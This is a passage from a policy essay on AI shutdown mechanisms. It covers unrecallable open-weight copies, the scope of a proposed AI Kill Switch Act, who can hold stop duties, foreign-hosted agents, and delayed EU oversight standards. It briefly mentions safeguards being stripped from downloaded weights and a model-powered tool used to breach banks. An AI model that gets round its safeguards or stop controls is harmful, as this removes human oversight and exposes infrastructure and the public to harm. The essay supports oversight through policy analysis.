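### Copies that nobody can recall

This division of duties assumes that the model's developer can stop it. The publisher of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but it can't stop the copies people already have or prevent them from passing those copies on. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that someone with the weights can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. A stop command that depends on software shipped with the weights is no more reliable, since the user controls that software too.

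The committee cites an American developer that found in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Yet an open-weight model can be easier for its user to stop than a hosted one. A power company that runs its own copy can turn it off without asking anybody, and no supplier or foreign government can turn it off against the company's wishes. But the company may not have a replacement. According to IANS, DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately but would need about six months to replace one that was embedded in a larger system. A delivery app can tolerate six months without an AI feature, but a utility that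 would need that long to replace a model needs a fallback before it connects the model.

Open weights are therefore the hardest case both for misuse and for a central stop, one meant to reach every copy after someone discovers a dangerous fault or ability. The committee refers to public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions this autumn used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A criminal who runs a downloaded model will ignore a legal requirement to fit a brake, so the useful brakes are those that potential victims place on access to their own systems.

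### Would the AI Kill Switch Act cover a publisher?

The bill almost certainly doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights. Such a company may well meet the first condition, operating the technology, because it will have run the model for its own tests. But it must also offer the technology to third parties through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The better reading is that a download page isn't a similar mechanism, because with an interface or a hosted service the model stays on the provider's computers, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. A company that gives its weights away is also unlikely to earn the $500 million a year from them that the revenue condition requires.

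A company that publishes weights and also sells a hosted version could qualify through its sales. It would then have to be able to "shut down such technology", but the bill doesn't specify whether this includes copies others have downloaded. If the requirement covers those copies, no large developer covered by the bill could publish its weights and obey the law. Congress could settle this by limiting the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control, as in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed.

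The Secretary could bring publishers into the tier through the yearly update of the definitions, but they would still have no way to recall a copy. The change would in effect ban publishing the largest models in the United States, while Chinese publishers with no American business could continue. If Congress wants such a ban, it should debate it openly.

The bill can cover some companies that run open models made by others, because its definition of a covered entity doesn't depend on who developed the technology. A cloud company that hosted an expensive enough open model and earned $500 million a year from it would need a brake. So would the maker of a product like Cursor, if its revenue was high enough and the cost of the base model counted toward the threshold. Airbnb probably wouldn't be covered, since it earns its money from rentals and not from the model it uses to answer guests.

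### Who can carry the duty instead

If the publisher can't stop the copies, the law has to place the duty on people who can stop them or limit what they do.

**Deployers** are the obvious choice, because whoever runs a copy can turn it off. EU law already gives a provider's duties to a deployer that repurposes a system for a high-risk use. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that the same applies to a deployer that substantially modifies someone else's system or sells it under its own name. A company that turned a downloaded model into control software for a power station would therefore be responsible for the brake and could not shift that responsibility to a publisher in another country.

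**Hosting companies** that run a model for customers in the cloud can suspend it, and one company may serve hundreds of deployers at once. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended in June that the Commerce Department establish security-testing practices for cloud providers that deploy models from untrusted developers. A test of the stop mechanism would be a natural addition to those practices.

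A platform that only distributes files, as Hugging Face does for many models, can't stop a model after someone downloads it. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, leaves open whether such platforms should have a legal duty to carry out basic integrity checks, but criticises a system in which nobody is responsible for harm from hosted models. Integrity checks can catch a file that someone has tampered with, but they don't provide a way to stop a model. A platform could at least let users sign up for safety notices, similar to the recall letters car makers send to owners, though this would miss anyone who got a copy from someone else.

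Equipment makers are the best group to regulate for critical infrastructure. A local switch on a pump controller works against any model from any country, even if nobody knows which model the agent uses. The main drawback is the time it would take, because utilities keep equipment for decades and would have to add switches to what they already own. The switch also can't stop harm that involves no equipment, such as hacking.

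Without waiting for a general law, public buyers can refuse to buy AI products whose sellers can't name the models inside and demonstrate a stop mechanism. The current American debate is mostly about where models come from. The House chairs want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and Cotton wants a ban for agencies and contractors. A CNAS commentary in August rejected both banning the models and ignoring their risks. The administration has considered a milder measure, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

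There may be good security reasons to avoid Chinese models, but a model's country of origin doesn't determine whether its user can stop it. The House chairs also call for an American open-weight programme, and an American publisher couldn't recall its copies either. A purchasing rule about brakes would cover both countries' models and might also change what utilities buy. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security for "a lower front end cost". If he is right, a voluntary code would not be enough.

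### Systems run from abroad

A utility in Ohio might rent an AI agent that runs on servers in Singapore. The US bill would let the Secretary investigate outside the country "consistent with applicable law", which in practice requires the cooperation of the other government or the company. A company with no American staff or property could ignore a subpoena and a fine. The US government could tell internet providers to block the company's service, but customers could often bypass the block.

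The government has much more power over the utility. It can require the utility to disconnect the agent and send an inspector to check. Disconnecting the agent protects the pumps, but not American companies that the same agent might attack from Singapore. Stopping the agent itself would require Singapore's help. Each government could prepare by naming an office that accepts urgent stop requests at any hour, although a government that benefits from the system or doubts the evidence may refuse.

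The opposite danger is that a foreign supplier or government stops a system that ought to keep running, as happened to foreign customers of Anthropic in June. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. One country can't forbid another to cut off access.

To guard against both dangers, critical infrastructure should be able to disconnect from any foreign AI service and keep working, all without help from abroad. An inspector could test this by cutting a plant's link to the service at a quiet hour and checking whether the plant keeps working.

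### Europe's postponement and the missing standards

The EU has gone furthest towards enforcing a stop requirement but has already had to postpone it. Under the Digital Omnibus, most duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including human oversight, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

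The Council of the European Union's text gives two reasons. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment systems. Companies would have had to prove compliance without an agreed method, in some cases to an authority that wasn't ready.

A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty into detailed requirements. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Without a standard, a company can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what a stop "in a safe state" requires, and the regulator may disagree.

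The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith recalled that the European standards bodies originally planned to finish by August 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional shortcut. If a draft won approval in the public enquiry, the bodies could skip the final vote and leave the remaining comments for the next version. But the first important draft, on quality management, failed in the enquiry. It attracted 1,288 comments and too little support from national members, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the trade union confederation ETUC helps to produce.

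That standard was out by July 2026. That month, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government, still showed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as under development. The finished standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow it and still not know how quickly its system must stop.

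The most important missing standard for brakes is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, covers the right subjects, including reaction time, overloaded overseers and what to do when people can't technically intervene in real time. It also has clauses on overriding an output, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. The public enquiry ran until 7 October, and DIN still listed the standard as a draft in mid-November. A separate international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was also unfinished in July.

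CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, which inspectors need to detect lapses. That is a year after the bodies submitted it for enquiry. If the human oversight standard also takes a year from its publication as a draft in August 2026, companies will have less than four months to apply it before the December 2027 deadline. Another failed vote could use up that time.

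The standards process has drawn complaints about transparency as well as speed. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). ETUC notes that ongoing projects are confidential, and DIN sells its edition of the oversight draft from €105.20. Openness may slow the work a little, but few of the people who live downstream of a waterworks sit on standards committees, and they have an interest in how fast its AI must stop.

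Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay is easier to defend for the brake than she allows, because a requirement nobody knows how to test would produce mostly paperwork. But some duties don't need a technical standard. The EU could already have required operators of critical infrastructure to list the AI systems that can control their equipment, name the person on each shift who may disconnect them, and show an inspector once a year that the switch works.
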